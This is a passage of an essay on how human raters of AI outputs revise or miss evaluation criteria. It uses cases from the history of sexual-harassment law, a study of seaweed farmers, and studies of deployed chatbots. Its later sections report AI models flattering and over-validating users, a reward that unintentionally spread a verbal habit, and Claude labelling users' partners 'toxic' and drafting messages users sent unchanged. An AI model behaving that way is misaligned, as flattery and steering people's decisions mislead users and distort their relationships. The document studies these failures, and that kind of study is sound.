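Recent studies confirm that people revise their criteria, though most give little information about how often. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) gave 12 practitioners 25 minutes to refine an AI system's scores on tasks such as screening résumés. Participants discovered criteria gradually by looking at the outputs, and one asked, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" Several members of the team had also worked on the EvalGen study, so this is not an independent replication.

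Seeing another judge's verdicts can also prompt evaluators to revise their criteria. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a project in which education experts compared a chatbot's outputs with an AI judge's scores. The experts disagreed with some of the scores, and their own criteria became more descriptive during the review.

In *iRULER* (2026), six people revised rubrics and pieces of writing with the help of a language model, and were satisfied after an average of 1.9 rounds. This measures when people stop, and they could be satisfied well before they have found everything there is to find, as the father who posted pictures of his daughter was for years.

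More than half of the participants in the EvalGen study said they would have liked to keep revising their checks. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because people were adapting them to the outputs, and a new model or prompt would produce different outputs. They compare this to a court, whose standards are never fully settled because new cases keep arriving.

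A more useful measure would be how many new criteria people add for every ten outputs they grade. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) describes a procedure that could supply the data. A language model compares experts' comments with an existing rubric, then keeps each criterion, strengthens its wording, or adds a new one where the comments raise something the rubric doesn't cover. If additions became rare, the rubric would be nearly complete for those experts and that kind of output. Additions might become common again with different experts or a different model.

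When criteria change, old and new scores are no longer comparable. Chen and colleagues warn that an apparent improvement may come from the changed standard. For example, a model that has not improved could have 30% of its outputs fail when every entity must be a proper noun, but 15% when only most must be. Evaluators can avoid this by regrading the old outputs under the new criteria. The same problem affects rubrics that are updated automatically during training, as in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025).

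### Learning or inconsistency

Evaluators may change their criteria because they are inconsistent, not because they have learned something. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They argue that some ratings of AI outputs similarly reflect no real preference, and that others depend on whatever is salient at the time.

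They propose detecting this by showing raters the same item twice, rewording it, or changing the order of the options. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

A rater who learns something between two showings of the same item also looks inconsistent. Suppose a rater thinks of privacy halfway through the day and fails an output she passed that morning, while a colleague who never thinks of privacy passes it both times. If a developer gives less weight to inconsistent raters, the only person who noticed the problem loses influence. Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four categories, none of which is for a rater who has learned something.

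People can be fairly consistent when the question stays the same. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two responses were, then rated some of the pairs again after a long delay. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. This makes it less likely that criteria drift is only noise, although judging similarity is a different task from judging quality.

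Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026), in *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, tested whether annotators learn as they label, and found some signs that they do. Twenty-five people labelled dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Each person labelled 30 dialogues, then about 174 others, then the first 30 again from scratch. They chose the influence techniques from a list of 20, but described the possible consequences in their own words.

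The psychologists and communication experts named an average of 2.28 consequences per dialogue the first time and 3.27 the second. Parents, teachers and adolescents hardly changed, from 2.45 to 2.51. The number of techniques people picked from the list also stayed about the same overall, at 2.43 and 2.42. Random inconsistency would not normally cause such a clear increase among the experts. The result suggests that learning can go unnoticed when people choose from a fixed list, since the increase appeared only in answers they wrote freely.

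However, the question-and-answer session that the researchers held after the first round may have encouraged people to write more. The researchers also acknowledge that a higher count is not necessarily better, because they had no correct answers to compare it with. They report that people became more aware of effects beyond a single person, but the share of such effects among the consequences they classified rose only from 21% in the first round to 25% in the second.

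A systematic change in how someone evaluates is not necessarily an improvement. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compared one expert's readings of three Sumerian myths, made months apart. The expert divided each text in much the same places both times but labelled the parts differently. The two sequences of labels were much the same but started one step apart. The change was systematic, but neither reading was clearly better.

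A researcher could tell learning from inconsistency by looking at which verdicts change. Suppose a rater passes 100 outputs, ten of which reveal something private. She then thinks of privacy, and a week later she marks all 100 again in a different order. If she has learned to look for privacy violations, she might fail nine of the ten and change only two or three of the other 90 verdicts. If she is merely inconsistent and changes one verdict in ten at random, she would fail about one of the ten and nine of the others.

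A test for overfitting would need two groups of evaluators to grade different sets of outputs and then grade each other's. Criteria that both groups still accept after the swap are less likely to be products of a particular sample. A third group should revise its criteria without seeing any outputs, to show how much criteria change through reconsideration alone.

Existing studies support the claim that people extend their criteria when they have varied outputs, time and freedom to revise. We cannot tell from these studies how many violations nobody noticed, because the only evidence of new criteria came from the participants. Even the careful checks by Hosking and colleagues covered only types of error they had already listed. To measure what evaluators miss, researchers would have to plant violations without telling the evaluators, as Drew and colleagues did with the gorilla.

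## How a value comes to be noticed and named

The graders whose criteria drifted revised them within a single sitting. Evaluators take years to notice other considerations, and they notice some only after someone has suffered. Americans had no common name for sexual harassment until 1975, and philosophers still disagree about what its victims understood before then.

### From private distress to a rule

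*Transparency Politics and Its Limits* (Clanchy, 2023) retells the story of Carmita Wood, who started work in a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell University in 1966. Five years later she became the first woman to hold the post of administrative assistant, which brought her into regular contact with a distinguished professor. He brushed against her breasts while reaching for papers and stood in her line of sight jiggling a hand in his pocket. She developed chronic arm pain that several doctors could not relieve. She quit in 1974 after failing to get a transfer.

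People who resigned could get unemployment benefits in New York only if the state accepted that they had a good reason. When an official asked Wood for her reason, she could say only that it was personal. The state rejected her claim and then her appeal. In 1975 she went to a former colleague, Lin Farley, whose women's group met to discuss its members' experiences. Every member had been through something similar. They decided to hold a public meeting and needed a name for the subject so they could advertise it. Someone suggested "sexual harassment".

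Wood's trouble, taken alone, might have come from one unpleasant man or from something about her, and thinking harder about her case could not have ruled out either explanation. Both became much less plausible once a group of women described the same thing. The name then let strangers recognise their own experience in an advertisement.

Neither the comparison nor the name gave officials a test to apply. Courts and regulators took another decade to develop one, even though Congress had banned sex discrimination at work in 1964. In *Barnes v. Train* (1974), a federal judge dismissed the complaint of Paulette Barnes, who said that her supervisor had abolished her job because she refused an affair with him. The judge reasoned that she had suffered because she refused the affair, not because she was a woman. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1977, reasoning that the supervisor would not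 have made the same demand of a man.

In 1980 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the ban, issued guidelines with three tests. Unwelcome sexual conduct counts as harassment if a person's job depends on submitting to it, if the employer bases decisions on how the person responds, or if it interferes with the person's work or makes the workplace hostile. An official who had never met Wood could now apply these tests to her account. The Supreme Court accepted claims of a hostile workplace in 1986.

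The judge in 1974 had the facts, and he had sex discrimination in mind because Barnes had alleged it. Naming it did not change his verdict. The appeals court needed an argument for why the conduct fell under a rule that everyone already accepted.

A name can also direct attention away from part of a problem. In *White Feminist Gaslighting*, Berenstain argues that treating harassment as a matter of sex alone hides the role of racism and immigration status. She cites a 2010 study in which 80% of women farmworkers in California's Central Valley had experienced sexual harassment at work. An investigator who asks only about sexual conduct could record each incident and still miss that a foreman has more power over a worker without papers.

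### Whether Wood lacked a concept or a hearing

The philosopher Miranda Fricker made Wood's case a central example in her book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). She calls the wrong a hermeneutical (interpretive) injustice. Someone suffers it when she cannot make sense of an important experience or explain it to others, in significant part because people like her have had too little say in shaping their society's shared concepts. Fricker argues that Wood had no suitable concept to offer the official because women lacked that influence, which makes her failure an injustice and not merely bad luck.

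Fricker (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, places such cases on a scale. Wood is at one end because, in Fricker's view, she could not make proper sense of the experience even to herself. Joe, whom a religious fanatic stalks in Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, is at the other end. He knows exactly what is happening and could explain it to almost anyone, but the police form has no box for it. His case matches the weak version of the claim about evaluators, in which people notice a violation but the form leaves no room to report it. Wood, as Fricker describes her, is more like the manager with the condolence letter, who felt that something was wrong but could not say what.

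Several philosophers reply that Wood understood her experience perfectly well. Rebecca Mason argues in *Two Kinds of Unknowing* (2011) that Fricker mistakes the concepts of dominant groups for everybody's concepts. A gap in the dominant groups' concepts can mean that victims do not understand their experience, or that powerful people are culpably ignorant of something the victims understand. In *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice* (2012), Gaile Pohlhaus calls it "willful hermeneutical ignorance" when people in dominant positions refuse to use concepts that others have developed from experience. Medina (2013), in *Imposed Silences and Shared Hermeneutical Responsibilities*, objects to ascribing a gap to a whole society, because particular people fail to make themselves understood to particular listeners, who may not respond properly even when the speaker finds the right words.

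Wood's own words support the critics. Berenstain reports that at her hearing Wood called the professor a "dirty old man" who made "palpably sexual gestures" and treated women as inferior beings. Before she left the job, she had also complained to his superior, who dismissed the complaint. The complaint is stronger evidence than her testimony, which conversations with other women could have influenced. Clanchy adds that someone with no idea what was wrong would be unlikely to have turned to a feminist discussion group for help. Berenstain also quotes Nancy White, a Black woman whose experience went back much further and who had worked for pay for more than 64 years. White described white men harassing Black women because nobody could stop them, so she already understood harassment as an abuse of power before she had the later name for it.

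These sources don't establish everything Wood thought in 1973. She may have known that the professor was degrading her without seeing her case as an example of a wider kind of mistreatment, or as a reason an unemployment office might accept. Either way, her case counts against the strong form of the claim, at least for the person who suffers the violation. Even Fricker describes Wood as finding the treatment upsetting, intimidating and demeaning, and the violation showed in Wood's health and in her decision to leave.

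The official who judged her claim had no such signal. Evaluators are usually in the same position, because any harm from what they approve falls on someone else. When a chatbot's reply reveals a stranger's diagnosis, the rater feels nothing, but the stranger might object at once and in plain terms. If Mason and the others are right, asking raters to reflect harder won't reveal the missing criterion. People outside the panel may already have it, and the developer has to ask them and take their answers seriously.

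Clanchy discusses two remedies that do not require a new concept. The first, from Fricker, is for listeners to recognise that a speaker may be struggling because the available words fit badly, and to give her more credit for that reason. A developer could treat "I don't like this one, but I can't say why" as a reason to investigate a reply. Clanchy's more radical remedy is to remove the need to explain. With a universal basic income, Wood would not have needed an official to understand why she left. Similarly, a clinic could let patients withdraw a message from their records without giving a reason.

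### Years of evidence about a neglected dimension

Wood knew from her distress that something was wrong. Many neglected dimensions cause no distress, so people may learn nothing about them from experience. In *Learning Through Noticing*, Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) studied this among seaweed farmers in the Nusa Penida district of Indonesia. The farmers cut raw seaweed into pieces called pods, tie the pods to lines in shallow water and harvest them five or six weeks later. They had farmed seaweed for 18 years on average, with many crops a year.

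Of the 489 farmers surveyed, 86% could not say how large their pods usually were, and 87% would not guess the best size. Only 1% or 2% had no answer when asked about the spacing of their lines or the best distance between pods.

The researchers' model explains how this can last.

1. The harvest depends on many dimensions, and the farmer starts with a belief about how likely each one is to matter.
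2. Keeping track of a dimension takes effort, so he tracks only those that seem worth it.
3. On the dimensions he ignores, his choices vary at random and he does not remember them.
4. He therefore cannot connect those choices with good or bad harvests, and his belief that they do not matter survives.

Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 2% chance that pod size matters (the numbers here are invented). If it does, getting it right would be worth $100 a season. Tracking it takes effort that he values at $5. The expected gain is only $2, so ignoring pod size is sensible given his beliefs. But if pod size does matter, he loses $100 every season and won't learn this from his harvests. Hanna and colleagues prove that such losses can be arbitrarily large even when tracking takes very little effort. In their model, farmers make mistakes only on dimensions they do not track.

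The researchers then ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers. For 65 farmers, they sorted the pods the farmer had cut as usual by size (small, medium and large) and planted each size on separate lines. For the other 52, they planted pods of set weights over a wider range and also tested two spacings. Based on the trial yields, a typical farmer in the first group could expect about 7% more income from using the best of his existing sizes instead of his average one, compared with a 38% gain in the second group. Nobody measured the farmers' later incomes. The farmers did track spacing, and 80% of those tested on it did best at 15 centimetres, which was already the average distance.

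The farmers were present for the planting, weighing and recording, so they had access to all the data. In the first follow-up survey, their pod sizes had not changed significantly compared with those of farmers outside the trial. The team then gave each farmer a table of his own results and explained the difference between his usual pod size and the one that did best. About two months later, the participants' pods were about 7 grams heavier relative to the comparison group's, which averaged about 95 grams. The share who reported changing a technique was 16 percentage points higher than the comparison group's 11%.

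The 7 grams is an imprecise estimate, significant only at the 10% level and not significant in a version that allows for fixed differences between farmers. The contrast between the two follow-ups has stronger statistical support (p = 0.003, or 0.015 in the second version). Some farmers may also have been following advice, because the table showed them which size was best. But before the trial, only about 10% had said they would change their methods because a government or charity recommended it, compared with about 40% who said they would because of results from other plots.

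These farmers knew about pod size, since the survey had asked them about it and the trial was about it, but they changed only when they saw that it mattered. Hanna and colleagues also distinguish between knowing about something and seeing that it matters, and point out that doctors dismissed hand-washing long after others had suggested a link with mothers' deaths. The farmers resemble the father who shrugged when a friend mentioned that his daughter might mind the photographs, rather than the person who forgot about the wheelchair and needed only a reminder.

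A developer could give raters a similar table of their own verdicts, showing, for example, that they approved 38 of the 40 replies that named a third party. But somebody has to think of the feature to tabulate. Hanna and colleagues had reason to think pod size might matter, because charities elsewhere in Indonesia were already giving advice on it. The farmers could also compare harvests, an outcome they cared about. A table of approvals contains no such independent result, so it can show raters what they have been approving but not that it matters. Complaints from the third parties would come closer to providing one.

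Under this model, mistakes should also cluster on dimensions where people cannot describe their own practice. A developer could therefore look for values that raters may be missing fairly easily, for example by asking raters at the end of the day how many replies had mentioned someone other than the user. A rater who had no idea was probably not keeping track of such mentions.

### Values that form when something goes wrong

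In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), the American philosopher John Dewey argued that people mostly act from habit and have no occasion to value anything until some trouble arises, such as an unmet need or a conflict between impulses. They then look into what is wrong, form an idea of what would put it right, and act on that idea. The consequences show how good the idea was, so evidence can support or undermine a value much as it can a hypothesis.

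Dewey thought it a mistake to judge an end apart from the means of reaching it. He illustrated this with a comic tale by Charles Lamb, in which people discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, and then burn down a house whenever they want more. Someone who judged only the pork would find nothing wrong. A rater makes the same mistake by judging how helpful a reply is without considering whose records went into it.

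Dewey's account fits Wood, whose trouble was severe, and the farmers before the trial, whose harvests were good enough that nothing prompted them to look at pod size. It also suggests why raters might keep missing a violation indefinitely. When a chatbot reveals someone's details, the trouble happens to that person and doesn't disrupt the rater's work.

People may not need trouble to notice a value, however. They pick up values from parents, friends and books, and the farmers changed their methods after reading a table, without a failed harvest. Dewey could answer that the table caused trouble by showing them what they were losing. His theory would then hold, but "trouble" would mean almost anything that makes a person reconsider.

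The philosopher Ibo van de Poel applies similar ideas to technology. In *Design for value change* (2021) he distinguishes five kinds of change: a new value emerges, an existing value becomes relevant to a technology, priorities among values shift, people understand a value differently, or they translate it into different rules and design requirements. *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (2022), which he wrote with Olya Kudina, builds on Dewey and argues that technology causes such changes by putting people in situations where their existing values give no clear guidance.

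These distinctions make unformed values look rarer. The father would presumably have asked an adult friend before publishing pictures of her. He already valued consent, and putting a family album online raised the question of whether consent applied to a small child. Similarly, the appeals court in Barnes's case changed its understanding of what equality at work ruled out, rather than inventing the value. Only the first of van de Poel's five kinds requires a value that nobody held before.

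### Whether a value formed later can have been violated earlier

In other cases, the evaluator did not hold the value at the time, even in a narrower form. Suppose a rater approves a reply in March and by June cares about something it got wrong. Whether the reply violated a value in March depends partly on whose values are in question. The professor wronged Wood regardless of what the official at the unemployment office cared about, and a reply can likewise wrong a third party without conflicting with any of the rater's values.

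On the discovery view, people discover values as they discover facts, and a wrong can exist before anybody can name it. Clanchy writes in this spirit when he says that the professor sexually harassed Wood, though the term did not exist when it happened. The members of Farley's group also recognised their own past experiences in Wood's story, as we would expect if they had discovered something. If this view is right, the rater's approval in March was a mistake, though perhaps a blameless one. The developer should then correct the old rating and retrain any reward model trained on it.

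Not every change in the rater's judgment is a discovery. If she merely grows tired of bullet points, it would be strange to say that every bulleted reply she approved in March had violated a value. The discovery view needs a way to tell discoveries from other changes, beyond the rater's feeling that she has found something out.

The construction view holds that there was no settled value to find. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often build a preference when asked for it, from whatever considerations seem relevant. Ghafouri and colleagues apply this to human feedback by examining 44 cases in which a rater's scores for the same reply differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning answers with no opinion behind them, and 14 as constructed preferences. One rater gave a chatbot's routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.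 Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

If the rater constructs her verdicts when she is asked for them, each one records what she had in mind that day, and the verdict from June does not correct the one from March. The developer should keep both, note the conditions under which she gave them, and decide which conditions should count. If her March verdict was a non-attitude, she had no preference for the reply to violate, and Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or downweight the rating.

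The 44 cases cannot show how common this is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent and classified them by their own reading of the content. The view also fits some people badly. Ghafouri and colleagues list stability over time and the power to predict what a person does among the signs of a genuine preference. Wood endured the professor's behaviour for years, complained about it and gave up her job over it, so no questionnaire constructed her objection to it.

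On another view, whether someone already held a value depends on what they would later endorse. Peter Railton gave a well-known version in *Moral Realism* (1986), where a person's good is what they would want for their actual self if they were fully informed. Applied to evaluators, this implies that the photographs violated one of the father's values all along if he would have objected once he understood what they would mean to his daughter. The rater's approval in March is then provisional, and the verdict she reaches when better informed replaces it retrospectively.

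But people who judge later do not always know more. Two participants in the EvalGen study relaxed their rule about proper nouns after seeing the model's outputs, and a rater who sees private details every day might stop minding them. Her later endorsement would then excuse every leak. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a system built to capture people's values can also shape them. Such a system could earn approval by changing what people accept. So a later endorsement should count only if it comes about in the right way, for instance because the rater has heard from the people affected and not because she has got used to the problem. Even then, it isn't obvious when to stop, since the daughter may hate the pictures at 14 and treasure them at 30.

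I think the most plausible account of the photographs is that the daughter had an interest from the beginning in what strangers could see of her, and her father recognised it later. So he violated her interest before he held the value. Someone who believes that nothing matters until a person cares about it will reject this account, and no experiment on raters could settle the disagreement.

The theories differ more than their practical consequences do. If the father's pictures are still online, strangers can still see them, so even someone who thinks he constructed his new value has a reason to apply it to those pictures now. For the same reason, a clinic that adds privacy to its criteria should recheck the replies it has already approved, starting with any that patients can still open. But a rater who has come to dislike bullet points doesn't need to revisit old replies.

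## What users and testers missed in deployed AI systems

Companies that run chatbots sometimes add a criterion to their tests only after releasing a model that falls short on it. OpenAI did this in spring 2025 with sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them too readily. On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and on 28 April it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through review.

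### How a sycophantic model passed its tests

OpenAI trains its models with several rewards at once, such as for whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how the model used memory, and included some newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

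An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives a frank reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives the frank reply 5 and the flattering one 8. If the ratings count for 30% of the total, the frank reply scores higher, 7.1 to 6.6. If they count for 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.0 to 6.5. Two changes that each shift the balance partway toward flattery could pass separate tests and still produce a model that flatters users when the company combines them.

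None of the tests that OpenAI ran before launching the updated model measured sycophancy. Results on its standard sets of test questions generally looked good. Its safety tests dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do. In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new model while the company tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of replies and how much they used it. These users seemed to like the update.

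OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model. Some said this one felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but according to OpenAI nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the model's good metrics than to this vague unease, and later called that the wrong decision.

The tests did not cover sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while and some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on chatbots. The company's published guidelines for its models also explicitly discourage sycophancy. The value was therefore already formed, and the testers were more like the manager who would not sign the condolence letter but could not say why. A form with a line about flattery might have been enough to turn their unease into an objection.

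Press reports suggest that some testers needed no such help. A New York Times investigation, which Khaleej Times reprinted as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found the new version too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. But if the team named the problem before the launch, the company had noticed it. The Decoder, summarising the same investigation, reports that management approved the release to prioritise engagement. If Fricker's critics are right, Carmita Wood had a similar difficulty, because she could describe what was wrong but the people with the power to act gave it too little weight.

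The public noticed the flattery within days. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes a user who wrote "Oh God, please stop this" after ChatGPT praised them for saying something deep. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could clearly see that the model was not behaving as intended.

Some people in the A/B tests may have disliked the flattery too. A thumbs-down does not record a reason, and a minority of irritated users would lower the average only a little. After the launch, people could post replies they had received, and others could recognise the same tone in their own. Members of Lin Farley's group did something similar when they compared their experiences at work.

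Earlier signs had looked like praise, so anyone counting complaints would have left them out. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (The Star, 2025), another reprint of the investigation, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails in March. The senders said they were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT and that it understood them as no person ever had.

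In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account, it added that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Flattery matters more to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone fixing a spreadsheet. In van de Poel's terms, an existing value had become more relevant to the technology because people were using it differently. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy before launches and would let testers' impressions block a release even when the metrics look good.

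### A habit that shows only in the totals

A tester who talks to a model for an hour can sense flattery because it appears in many replies. Other faults are harmless in any single reply and too rare to notice in an hour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one that took months to trace.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in its replies asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

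Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated further. At the time, ChatGPT offered several personalities, including "Nerdy", which instructed the model to be playful. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of goblin mentions, so goblins came up about 78 times as often per reply with Nerdy as without it.

The researchers then compared replies from training that mentioned goblins or gremlins with replies to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to the replies with creatures, which nobody had intended.

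The reward explained the goblins in Nerdy replies but not the ones elsewhere, because OpenAI had applied it only with the Nerdy setting. The researchers found that mentions had risen during training by nearly the same proportion without the setting as with it. Models can carry a habit from one situation to another, and developers can spread it further by using a model's own replies as examples in later training. A search of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

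OpenAI dropped the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. By then it had started training GPT-5.5, which had the same habit. Employees who tried that model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed the habit immediately because they now knew what to look for.

A single rater had little chance of discovering the habit. Suppose one reply in 2,000 originally mentioned a goblin. A 175% increase would bring this to 2.75. A rater who read 100 replies would have about a 5% chance of seeing any goblin before the increase and a 13% chance after it. A rater who saw one would have no reason to object, because a goblin works well enough as a metaphor. But in a million replies, the count would rise from 500 to 1,375, which is hard to explain by chance.

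The fault shows only across many replies, so scoring replies one at a time cannot reveal it, even if the rubric mentions goblins. A rater who applied that part of the rubric sensibly would pass each reply, while a strict rater would penalise even a fairy tale. This differs from a forgotten value, since everyone at OpenAI presumably knew that a chatbot should not repeat itself. Each person saw too few replies to know that it did.

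The goblin example is trivial, but people could miss violations of important values in the same way. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about disputes at work and suggests seeing a lawyer to 30% of men and 24% of women with similar problems. Each reply could be defensible, and a rater who cares deeply about equal treatment could approve all of them. To find the difference, someone would have to think of sorting the replies by the user's sex and counting how many suggest a lawyer.

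### Conversations that users approve of at the time

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has looked for harms that users might not report. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what they call disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values.

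A transcript seldom shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the user. An AI model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three counts. For example, a conversation has severe potential to distort beliefs if Claude confirms a delusion, and severe potential to distort value judgments if the user systematically hands moral decisions over to Claude.

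More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every answer except "severe". Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers make mistakes and caution against treating the rates as precise.

To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers used a second sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table combines the two samples, with the rates for severe cases taken from Anthropic's summary of the research. The last column covers conversations with signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted.

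| What the conversation might distort | Severe cases | Approval when the potential was moderate or severe | Approval when there were signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

Severe cases are rare, but milder ones are more common on some topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential on at least one count, compared with under 1% of those about software. In some relationship conversations, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user to leave. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send unchanged.

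The last two columns describe different conversations, and nobody rated the same conversation twice, so they don't show users approving of a conversation at first and regretting it later. Approval is low in the last column partly because of how the researchers identified these cases. They often recognised a distorted action by the user's regret, and people who have just written that they regret something are unlikely to click thumbs-up. A belief could count as distorted without any regret, and most users with distorted beliefs went on believing what Claude had told them.

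Some of the regret suggests that people had missed something. Users wrote "it wasn't me" about messages they had sent, and said they should have listened to their intuition. If they had that intuition at the time, they resemble the testers who felt that GPT-4o was slightly off. But a message that led to a break-up looks worse in hindsight than one that led to a date, whether or not it was authentic. The researchers could have learned more by asking people whose messages were well received whether they minded that Claude had written them.

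Users who gave high ratings may not have overlooked their own independence. Most of them had asked for a verdict or a script, with questions such as "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?", and some may have thought about deciding for themselves and preferred to be told. Sharma and colleagues say that the ratings could reflect a robust human desire to defer. The people whom Claude called toxic are a clearer case of something the ratings could miss, because they had an interest in a fair hearing and only the users who had asked about them gave ratings.

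Companies that train on such ratings would be rewarding these conversations, but a reward model may not match users' approval exactly. The researchers had one Claude model write 3,600 prompts designed to tempt a model into disempowering replies, kept the 360 most likely to succeed, and had another Claude model write 32 replies to each. They then used a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers to choose the best of many replies. Compared with choosing a reply at random, this did not much change how often replies were disempowering.

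A reward model that does not track whether replies are disempowering would be expected to produce roughly this result. The result could also come from a model that penalizes disempowerment in some replies and rewards it in others, so that the effects cancel out. The AI model that classified replies as disempowering was also inconsistent, which could have hidden a real difference.

### Good ratings for replies with bad effects

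Ratings of real conversations cannot show how a particular kind of reply affects people, because the raters differ in what they asked and why they chose to rate. Experiments can isolate that effect. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed users' actions, then tested how such endorsements affected 2,405 people.

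The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one test, the researchers gave them 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided against the writer each time, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. The Decoder describes a post by someone who had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The most popular human answer was that people are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o replied that the intention to clean up was commendable and that it was unfortunate the park had not provided bins, but did not mention whoever would have to take the rubbish down.

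In two of the three experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. One also varied how warm and human the reply sounded, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages. All participants then rated the reply or chatbot, how right they had been, and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise put things right. The table gives the average ratings of people who got the sycophantic version, relative to those who got the critical one.

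| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, author varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Quality of the advice | +9% | +15% | +9% |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice. Yet the sycophantic group was more willing to use the same source of advice again. Sycophantic advice would have scored better in an A/B test that tracked ratings and return visits, much as the April update did in OpenAI's tests.

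Nobody asked participants whether the advice had made them less likely to apologise, and they could not have known, because each saw only one version and the effect appears only when the two groups are compared. Someone who cared deeply about making peace could have that value in mind and still give the sycophantic chatbot top marks, unaware that they would have apologised after a different conversation. They lacked information, as did the people who judged the robotic hand from flat images.

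Some participants had thought about fairness and described sycophantic replies as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The 2025 preprint of the same paper reports that participants mentioned objectivity about equally often whichever version of the replies they saw. A reminder that advice should be impartial might not have changed these people's ratings, because they already believed the advice was impartial.

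But the replies may also have kept a consideration out of people's minds. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. If this affected what people thought about, it would be a problem for human feedback, because the output being judged would influence which dimensions people judge it on. An experiment could test this by asking half of the participants, just before they rate the advice, how well it took account of the other person. If they rated the sycophantic version lower than the other half did, people had probably not been thinking about that person without the prompt. If the ratings were the same, participants either thought the advice was fair or did not care.

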